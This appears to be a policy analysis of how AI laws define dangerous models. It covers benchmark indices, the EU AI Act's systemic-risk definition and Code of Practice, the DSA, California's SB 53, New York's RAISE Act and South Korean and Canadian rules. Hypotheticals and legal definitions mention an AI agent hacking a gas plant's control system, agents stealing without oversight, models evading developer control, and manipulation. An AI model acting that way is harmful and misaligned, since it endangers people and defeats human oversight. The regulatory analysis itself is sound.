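The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it easier to replace benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out a model borrowed from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that

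expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. The regulator could then phase out a saturated benchmark without retesting every older model.

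The index's scores also have margins of error. OpenAI's o1 scores between 140.9 and 143.7, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro between 142.6 and 147.3. Because these ranges overlap, an official would have reason not to base a legal distinction on the difference between the two models.

### Does a general score predict danger?

Hobbhahn and colleagues make a claim only about capability and leave open whether their method suits the Act's classification of systemic risk. For that classification to help prevent harm, though, models with the highest general scores should also tend to be more dangerous.

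General benchmark scores predict results on other general benchmarks. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores on each benchmark from the first principal component of the others. Their typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 when they predicted from training compute. This suggests that benchmarks would give regulators a better measure of general ability than compute would.

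The evidence that general scores also predict hazardous knowledge is strong but dated. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used PCA to give each of 26 chat models a general score, then compared these scores with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The paper reports these correlations as negative because it counts more hazardous knowledge as less safety. For comparison, it cites a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams.

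Those figures probably overstate how useful a general score would be to the AI Office. The smallest model in the sample had half a billion parameters and the largest had more than a hundred times as many, and a model that much larger will usually know more about almost anything. Epoch AI makes the same point about models released years apart, which tend to rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. The AI Office would mostly be comparing models near the frontier, where the differences are smaller. Ren and colleagues could estimate training compute for 21 of the models, and among these, compute tracked hazardous knowledge about as well as the general score did, with correlations of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86. The Act's compute threshold would have separated very large models from very small ones nearly as well as the general score.

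Some evidence suggests that models' abilities are becoming less correlated. Krakauer applied PCA to four benchmarks and found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. With a much larger set of benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the main component explains about half the variation. A weaker second component distinguishes models, mostly Anthropic's, that are good at agent tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. If developers have to work on each skill separately, a company's model could advance in a dangerous field without its general score rising much.

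Hacking ability is probably the easiest of these dangerous capabilities to track with a single score, although it may need a score separate from general ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of 23 cybersecurity tasks, found that most of them separate strong from weak models along one main dimension. Pimpale and colleagues used models' ratings from a public chat contest, a measure of general ability, to predict success rates of 55% to 66% in January 2026 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Their forecast was soon out of date, because that April Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which has essentially saturated Cybench. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

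Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give another rough comparison. On Epoch AI's general index, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two of them for hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind. The general index therefore roughly matches the gap in hacking ability, though it may slightly understate it.

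In biology, how well a benchmark indicates dangerous capability depends on what it asks a model to do. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examined 32 language models that generated protein sequences, including toxins. Models that produced valid sequences at higher rates also tended to produce hazardous ones at higher rates, with a correlation of 0.82. Part of that correlation is probably built in, because an invalid sequence is unlikely to work as a toxin. The two highest rates for any type of toxin came from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, neither of which was its developer's most capable model, so a regulator who looked only at the top of a general ranking could have missed both.

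Knowing about hazards is also different from giving harmful answers. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 models in biology and chemistry and found a correlation of 0.47 between a model's hazardous knowledge and the severity of its harmful answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.85, so there could be no relationship or a very close one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that small samples can mislead. Two safety benchmarks for AI agents had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but 0.02 across 18.

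Developers can also deliberately lower a model's WMDP score while largely preserving its general abilities, using "unlearning" methods described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), although a lower score doesn't prove that the hazardous knowledge is gone. A general score is also a poor guide to a model's propensity, or inclination, to use dangerous capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured this propensity and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings of general ability.

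A general score is probably most useful for deciding which models need closer testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses one this way in a template policy for developers not yet at the frontier. The template puts a general capability threshold before the thresholds for particular dangers, so a company with a weak model can put off expensive tests of whether it can, for example, help with chemical weapons. This works as long as dangerous abilities rarely appear in models with low general scores.

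### What a specialised model does to the method

Specialised models are the clearest exception. A protein model such as ESM3 can't answer exam questions in English, so it has no MMLU-Pro score to put into the formula. Statistical estimates can fill in a few missing scores, but they rely on the assumption that the model follows the usual pattern, which a specialised model doesn't.

A language model with one outstanding skill would score poorly even with a result for every benchmark. For example, a model that gets every HumanEval task right but only 50% on MMLU-Pro, 30% on GPQA-diamond and 50% on MATH-level-5 would score about 0.16, far below the reference. If the regulator tested in stages, it would stop after MMLU-Pro and never test the model's programming.

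Adding a benchmark for the dangerous skill might not help much, because PCA gives weight to benchmarks whose results rise and fall with the others. If skill at designing proteins had little to do with skill at mathematics or programming, a protein benchmark would get a weight near zero, and even the best protein-design model would gain almost nothing from it. The regulator could set a higher weight by hand, but a general-purpose chatbot might then fall below the threshold only because it was bad at designing proteins.

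A separate test for each dangerous field avoids this problem, but each test has to suit the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a model can do well on some biology benchmarks by picking up simple features such as sequence length. A benchmark that is a real test for one model can therefore be trivial pattern-matching for another.

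## What makes a risk systemic in EU law

A large compute total or a high benchmark score can put a model in the systemic-risk category, but neither identifies the harms its provider should look for. The provider must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

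Two harms make useful test cases. In one, a software company builds a hiring tool on a leading model, and the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. In the other, a chatbot built on the same model gives voters the wrong date for an election. Both harms could affect many people, though neither involves weapons or hacking.

### Spread through the value chain and impact on the market

The value chain is the series of companies between a model's developer and the people the model affects. If a hundred software companies build hiring tools on one model, a bias in that model can affect applicants at thousands of employers. Hacker and colleagues call this spread from a model into the products built on it "vertical" diffusion. Nearly any flaw in a widely sold model could spread this way, so this condition probably excludes few risks.

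The market condition is harder to interpret. Under Article 3(65), the impact on the market can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. Harm to fundamental rights is therefore not quite enough by itself, because the definition includes it only as a cause of market impact.

Hacker and colleagues describe two readings of "Union market". On the narrow reading, only economic effects count. This fits the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support its internal market. The hiring tool would probably still qualify, because it keeps good candidates out of jobs that suit them. The wrong election date would be much harder to include, because it mainly harms democracy.

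They prefer the broad reading, on which the EU market is a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights as part of its foundations. A large-scale violation of those rights would then itself be a market impact. They admit that the wording doesn't settle the question, and they want lawmakers to delete the market condition.

The market-impact condition may matter less in practice than on paper. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP suggests that a model could significantly affect the EU market. This inference concerns the model rather than any particular harm, but officials who infer market impact from compute seem unlikely to demand an economic study of each risk.

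### Three readings of "specific"

Most of the disagreement is about the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues say could have three meanings. It could refer to a category of risk, such as bioterrorism or disinformation, which would be systemic only if less advanced models posed no risk of that kind. It could refer to a level of risk, so that a risk older models also pose would count if it were significantly greater in the most advanced ones. Or it could mean only that the risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if many other models can do it too.

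Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure using only the internet, 6 in 100 when they also use an older model, and 15 in 100 when they use the newest model instead. If "specific" refers to categories, the risk isn't systemic, because the older model also helps a little. If it refers to levels, the risk can be systemic, because the newest model raises the success rate by ten percentage points and the older model by only one. If a shared capability is enough, the numbers hardly matter, because both models can explain a procedure in writing.

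| Meaning of "specific" | Help with biological weapons | Discrimination | False output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category of risk that only the most advanced models pose | Not systemic | Not systemic | Not systemic |
| A significantly higher level of risk in the most advanced models | Systemic if the newest models help much more | Depends on mixed evidence | Probably not systemic |
| A risk from any capability that the most advanced models have | Can be systemic | Can be systemic | Can be systemic |

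Hacker and colleagues conclude that "specific" refers to the level of risk, although they would have preferred a more open definition. Article 3(2) defines risk by probability and severity, both of which come in degrees. According to Recital 110, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks also "increase with model capabilities and model reach". If "specific" referred to categories of risk, the definition would exclude nearly every risk, including the biological and cyber risks listed in the recital, because older models pose some version of them too. If a shared capability were enough, it would be hard to explain why Article 51 uses benchmarks and a compute threshold, since neither is needed to identify models that can write text.

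They also cite the Code of Practice as a sign that only advanced abilities count, since its list of risky capabilities includes hacking and weapons development. This evidence is weaker because the same list includes using tools and processing several kinds of media, which fairly ordinary models can do.

If systemic risk depends on the level, advances in technology can remove risks, as well as models, from the category. If, a year later, many cheaper models also raised the novices' success rate to 15 in 100, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, even though more people could get the help. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk can be high in absolute terms and still fail this test.

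### Applying the test to discrimination and false output

For the hiring tool, the test is whether the most advanced models lead to significantly more discrimination than older ones. The studies that Hacker and colleagues collect have mixed results. Training larger models on human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because businesses use the most advanced models for more purposes and people trust them more, so subtle biases do more damage.

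Hacker and colleagues are more doubtful about false output. They see at best a "narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk, because newer models tend to make fewer errors. They cite a test on references for systematic reviews in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated at a rate of 40% and GPT-4 at 29%. The better model could still do more harm if its errors were more convincing. But if both models gave the same number of answers, and each error acted on did the same damage, people would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to act on GPT-4's errors (0.40 / 0.29) for the harm to be equal. To count as specific, the harm from GPT-4 would have to be significantly greater.

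They seem to apply the test unevenly. They count wide use as a reason to treat discrimination as systemic, but give it little weight for false output, even though wider use could easily outweigh a drop in the error rate. Suppose each user asks one question. An older model with a million users and a 40% error rate gives 400,000 false answers, while a newer one with 50 million users and a 29% error rate gives 14.5 million. If wide use counts, false output meets the test for a systemic risk almost as soon as the newer model becomes popular.

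The Act doesn't make clear whether a model's wide use should count in deciding if a risk is systemic. Recital 110 supports counting it, since it links systemic risk to reach as well as capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure reach and treats bias as a systemic risk that becomes relevant when many people use a model. But Article 3(65) mentions reach only in connection with market impact. A provider could reasonably argue that its model's biases affect more people because the model is popular, not because its capabilities are advanced.

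Environmental damage may pass the test more easily than discrimination or false output, although Recital 110 doesn't mention the environment. Hacker and colleagues argue that the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, partly because "reasoning" models compute for longer before they answer. The extra harm comes from the same computing that makes the models more capable, so it doesn't depend on how popular they are.

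### From Recital 110 to four specified risks

The harms listed in the recital include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. They also include negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The wrong election date fits this list both as false content and as harm to a democratic process. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but do not impose duties by themselves.

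The Code of Practice turns the list into instructions for providers. Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* starts with five types of risk, which match the five interests in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include threats to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment and non-human welfare. They also include concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. At this stage the Code covers a wider range of risks than Recital 110.

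The appendix then describes what makes a risk systemic. It treats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as essential characteristics and adds six contributing ones:

- The risk increases with a model's capabilities, or appears only at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
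- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

An engineered virus could have all six characteristics. The harm from biased hiring grows with a model's reach, and years of lost work are hard to restore, but the damage builds up slowly and no small group has to trigger it. The Code doesn't specify how many of the characteristics a risk needs, but those about speed and small numbers of actors make it easier to argue that a sudden catastrophe is a systemic risk than to argue the same of a harm that accumulates through millions of ordinary decisions.

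The appendix names four "specified systemic risks". The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain a weapon. The second, "loss of control", is that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third, "cyber offence", covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The fourth, "harmful manipulation", is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

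These four risks cover the harms in Recital 110 unevenly.

| Harm in Recital 110 | Specified risk that covers part of it | Example that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | CBRN, for accidents with such materials; loss of control | A train crash after a model makes an ordinary mistake |
| Disruption of critical sectors | Cyber offence; loss of control | Several hospitals that fail together because they rely on one faulty model |
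| Public health and safety | CBRN | Bad medical advice to millions of users |
| Democratic processes | Harmful manipulation | A wrong election date that nobody planned |
| Public security | CBRN; cyber offence | Radicalising content with no strategy behind it |
| Economic security | Cyber offence, for attacks on banks or payments | Financial losses without an attack |
| Illegal content | None directly | Fake intimate images of real people |
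| False content | Harmful manipulation, if it is strategic | Hallucinated facts |
| Discriminatory content | Harmful manipulation, if it exploits protected characteristics | Biased hiring or lending |

Most of the examples in the right-hand column come from ordinary errors and misuse, or from many organisations' dependence on the same product, rather than from an attacker or a model that has escaped human control. Shared dependence is the closest of these to the financial meaning of systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues make it the first of their four levels of AI systemic risk. They argue that if one leading model is biased, the same errors can spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

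### How other risks can come back in

A provider that has signed the Code must treat the four specified risks as systemic risks of its model. For any other risk, the European Commission sets out a process in Measure 2.1. The developer of the model inside the hiring tool would follow it like this.

The developer first lists risks that could be systemic. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1, which include risks to non-discrimination, so it would struggle to justify leaving discrimination off the list. It must also consider serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The Code names "discriminatory bias" and the tendency to hallucinate as possible sources.

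After this analysis, the developer decides which of the listed risks are systemic. If tests show that the new model is no more biased than its predecessors, the developer can argue for excluding discrimination because the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It can't use that argument to exclude a risk that the Code specifies. For example, it must still include the risk of a novice making a biological weapon, even if it is confident that the model doesn't improve the novice's chances.

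If the developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen and evaluate the model for it, much as it would for a biological weapon. It has more freedom to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, because the Code requires measurable tiers for the four specified risks but allows other criteria for other risks where tiers are unsuitable.

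New evidence or incidents can also put a risk back on the list. Providers must consider any evidence about biased models that the AI Office publishes. The Code's rules on serious incidents cover breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and a provider has 15 days to report a breach after learning that its model was involved. A run of discrimination cases against employers could therefore make it hard for the developer to keep treating the risk as minor. Under the Code's recitals, providers should also consider projected adoption rates when they identify systemic risks, which gives some support to counting wide use.

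### The dispute over fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the drafting of the Code between participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme societal or existential risks and those who wanted equal attention for harms such as discrimination, which may already be affecting vulnerable people. Equal attention would have made it harder for providers to estimate their costs. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise, but they object that risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk yet are almost absent from the four specified risks. They doubt that providers or the AI Office will make much use of Measure 2.1 for discrimination or hallucination.

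In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) objects more broadly to the Act, arguing that "systemic risk" is a proxy for lawmakers' uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do, and that the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what the term means. In finance, the concept rests on well-documented events such as the 2008 crisis, whereas Carey describes the systemic risks of AI models as speculative and diffuse. Carey cites a taxonomy with thirteen potential causes of systemic risk and fifty supporting factors. The Code's list of four harms avoids some of this uncertainty, but only for those harms.

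A company's decisions about the remaining risks may also be hard to see from outside. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) points out that providers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments only under limited conditions. The public may therefore never learn why a provider decided that discrimination, for example, was not a systemic risk.

The main defence of the Code is that its drafters could not go further than the Act. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, the experts who chaired the drafting say "the core component" of the Act's definition is that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. They asked the Commission to make clear that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Recital 111 supports them by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (quoted from Mishcon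 de Reya's *Recital 111* page).

Defenders can also point out that other rules cover, or will cover, much of what the four specified risks leave out. A hiring tool is a high-risk system under the Act, so the company that sells it will have its own duties, whatever the model's developer decides. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the same package prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content that depicts people without their consent. False output is less well covered, because many ordinary chatbots don't fall into any high-risk category.

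The Act does require specificity, as the chairs say, but this doesn't fully explain why they chose these four risks. Whether manipulation or discrimination meets that requirement depends on whether newer models are significantly worse than older ones. Yet providers must always assess manipulation, while discrimination counts only if a provider finds that it meets the definition. The appendix cites the "international approaches" in Recital 110 as part of the basis for the four, and the recital's summary of those approaches includes harmful bias and discrimination alongside biological weapons and hacking. The drafters could therefore have made discrimination a fifth specified risk without departing from the recital. The drawback is that every provider would have had to assess it, including those whose models turned out to be less biased than their predecessors.

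### The Digital Services Act's alternative

This argument largely doesn't arise under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because the act doesn't define systemic risk. According to Hacker and colleagues, Article 34 gives a non-exhaustive list of risks in four groups: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and harms related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being. Every service above the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users must assess all of these risks, whether or not smaller platforms pose them too. Nobody has to show an impact on the EU market, even though the DSA has the same treaty basis as the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

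The AI Act covers the model inside ChatGPT, and the DSA covers its search function. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. The resulting duties include risk assessments, mitigation measures, independent audits and access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

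If ChatGPT's search function gives voters the wrong election date, the error falls under the DSA's rules on elections. If a small company's chatbot makes the same error using the same OpenAI model, the DSA's systemic-risk duties don't apply to that company. Under the AI Act, OpenAI would have to consider the error only as a possible systemic risk of the model, and such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

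Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model, officials should presume that compliance with the DSA also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. Their example is xAI's Grok, which produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X. Testing the model alone could show that it could make such images, but not how widely X would spread them.

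The DSA's approach has a different weakness because it doesn't account for what a service can do until very many people use it. A model that gave a few thousand paying customers expert help with a dangerous virus would fall far below the threshold of 45 million users.

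## Laws that define catastrophe by deaths, damage or sector

A law can cover a model that could give expert help with a dangerous virus, regardless of how many people use it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, defines catastrophe by the number of potential victims and the amount of property loss. New York has adopted almost the same definition, while South Korea lists the fields in which AI mistakes matter most.

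### California's two figures and three causes

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the full text of the law, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

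The revenue threshold has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world and still not have to publish a safety framework. The legislature wanted to exempt smaller companies that are behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the Act's findings that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

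- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property loss. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so a model that only repeats a textbook poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. This exclusion works something like a test of uplift. The other source can't be another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. In the EU, by contrast, a risk may stop being systemic once many cheaper models pose it too.

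From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature did not ask it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay unless lawmakers change them.

### New York's definition before and after its amendment

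New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher casualty threshold. The version that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

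Under the 2025 text, harm inflicted by another person could be attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it. The person's conduct also had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and one that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated.

The 2025 text was broader than California's law. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for its training cost more than $5 million. The EU's compute threshold has no equivalent rule for distilled models.

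Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026 and which take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and repeats its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026).

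The amendment lowered New York's casualty threshold from 100 people to 51, which by itself makes the law stricter. But it also added the single-incident condition, dropped the rule on distilled models, and removed a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers seem to have chosen 51 to match California, rather than because of new evidence about what makes a catastrophe.

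### Federal proposals have not displaced the state laws

No federal measure had displaced either state's law by the end of November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which was a statute. The executive order, signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

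Congress could still override both laws. In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft that uses California's casualty figure (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The same two members then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that in November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Senate negotiators also have a draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

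### South Korea's list of sectors and Canada's lapsed bill

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, defines an AI system as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a field the Act lists. The system does not need to have caused harm. The listed fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions and student assessment. The government can add fields by decree.

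A separate safety duty applies only to systems that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold the government set by decree. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. A very large chatbot may therefore come under this duty without being classed as high-impact.

Canada considered a similar sector-based approach. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 of 2022, would have regulated "high-impact systems" but left the government to define them later. After criticism, the government proposed an initial list of seven classes, including systems for hiring, health care, policing and the moderation of online content. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

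### How common society-level risk duties are

Rules on assessing risks to a whole sector or society are common outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's measure, and found at least one such provision in 16 of the 20. It counted provisions on risks that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disrupt a sector, a lower threshold than the AI Act's.

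Most of these provisions are not law. Of the 20 jurisdictions, only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia had any in binding law, and only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties on developers. The binding provisions in Brazil and Australia do not apply to the companies that develop models. Brazil's, for example, apply to courts that use AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would add more provisions, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

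Public authorities must do the assessment under 46% of the provisions, and the United Kingdom accounts for a third of those. Schwab and colleagues chose their sample by hand and based their framework partly on the AI Act, which they admit favours the EU, but the gap between 16 jurisdictions and two is too wide for this to explain.

### Sixty injuries at a gas plant

In a hypothetical case, a fired technician uses a leading AI model to sabotage a gas compressor station. The explosion seriously injures 60 people and causes $200 million in damage, but nobody dies. The model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its developer has $2 billion in annual revenue, so they meet California's compute and revenue thresholds.

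The 60 injuries meet California's casualty threshold. The damage is far below $1 billion, but the law requires only one of the two thresholds to be met. The result then depends on how the technician used the model. If the model explained the safety valves and the technician then disabled them by hand, none of the listed causes applies, because the technician used none of the listed weapons and the model neither acted alone nor escaped anyone's control.

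If the technician instead gave an AI agent one short instruction, and the agent broke into the station's control system by itself, the incident would probably meet the definition. Lawyers could still argue over whether one instruction counts as "meaningful" human oversight, because the Act does not define the term. An attack that injured 5,000 people could still fall outside the definition if a hacker supervised the model at every step, because the definition depends on the cause as well as the number of victims.

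New York's amended act gives the same results. Under the 2025 version, neither form of the attack would have been a critical harm, because the attack fell short of the thresholds by 40 injuries and $800 million in damage. It might still have been a "safety incident", a category that included unauthorised use of a model if that use gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

In South Korea, the technician's chatbot would not become high-impact AI just because the target was an energy facility. The station's own control system could be high-impact if it used AI. The chatbot's developer might have had to consider sabotage under the compute-based duty, which has no casualty threshold. Canada's bill counted physical injury to individuals as harm, but its main duties depended on the class of system. The seven proposed classes did not include tools for sabotage. In the EU, the risk could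 be systemic whether the technician or the agent disabled the valves, if the most advanced models make such an attack significantly easier than older ones.

### Harm with no single incident

In a second invented case, chatbots give voters many slightly wrong answers, and campaigns fill social networks with AI-written posts. Over six years, the share of people who trust the official election count falls from 70% to 50%. Nobody is injured and no property is lost.

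California's definition and both versions of New York's would exclude this harm even if their thresholds were one injury or one dollar of damage, because it involves neither. California's law and New York's amended act also require a single incident, and this harm doesn't come from one. Canada's bill would have been hard to apply too, because it defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. South Korea's list of sectors omits elections but includes hiring, so it covers some slow harms, such as years of biased decisions about job applicants.

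| Definition | Sabotage with 60 injuries | Loss of trust in elections |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Covered if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea's high-impact AI | Covers the station's own AI, if any | Not covered unless a decree adds elections |
| South Korea's compute-based duty | Probably covered | Possibly covered |
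| Canada's lapsed bill | Injuries count, but the chatbot is not in a listed class | Not covered |
| EU's systemic risk | Covered if specific to the most advanced models | Covered on the same condition |

Legislators outside the United States do consider threats to democracy and manipulation of society. Schwab and colleagues found 15 risk-assessment provisions in their sample that named such harms, compared with 11 that named loss of control and 11 that named weapons, such as biological weapons. But few of these provisions bind model developers.

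Some gradual harms do add up to a sum that officials can count. If an AI agent acting without human oversight stole $200 from each of six million people, the total would be $1.2 billion, which would have been a critical harm under New York's 2025 text. Under the current wording in both states, a court would have to decide whether six million thefts were a single incident. According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, or to escalate a case because the harm is irreversible.

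### Numeric lines against open-ended definitions

A numeric threshold is useful because it settles many arguments in advance. A developer in California knows that it doesn't have to treat biased hiring or election errors as catastrophic risks, so its safety team can concentrate on weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control. An EU provider, by contrast, has to decide whether such harms are specific to high-impact capabilities, and legal scholars disagree about that. After a disaster, officials can count the injured, although they may still argue about which injuries were "serious".

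Before a disaster, the number of casualties can only be forecast. If the compressor station exploded at night, the explosion might injure 20 people instead of 60, even though the model had given the same help. No test of the model could show whether the attack would injure more or fewer than 50 people. Developers can probably tell a risk to a handful of people from a risk to thousands, but they can't tell 45 injuries from 55, so the figure of 50 is useful in advance only as a rough indication of scale.

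The numbers also cover only severity. California's law requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but does not attach a probability to either word. A developer might estimate that one model has a 2% chance of contributing to an attack that injures 40 people, and that another has a 0.01% chance of contributing to one that injures 10,000. The expected numbers of injuries are similar:

0.02 × 40 = 0.8

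0.0001 × 10,000 = 1

Only the second model can pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and only if a court considers a one-in-10,000 chance material. Like EU law, SB 53 doesn't specify a minimum probability.

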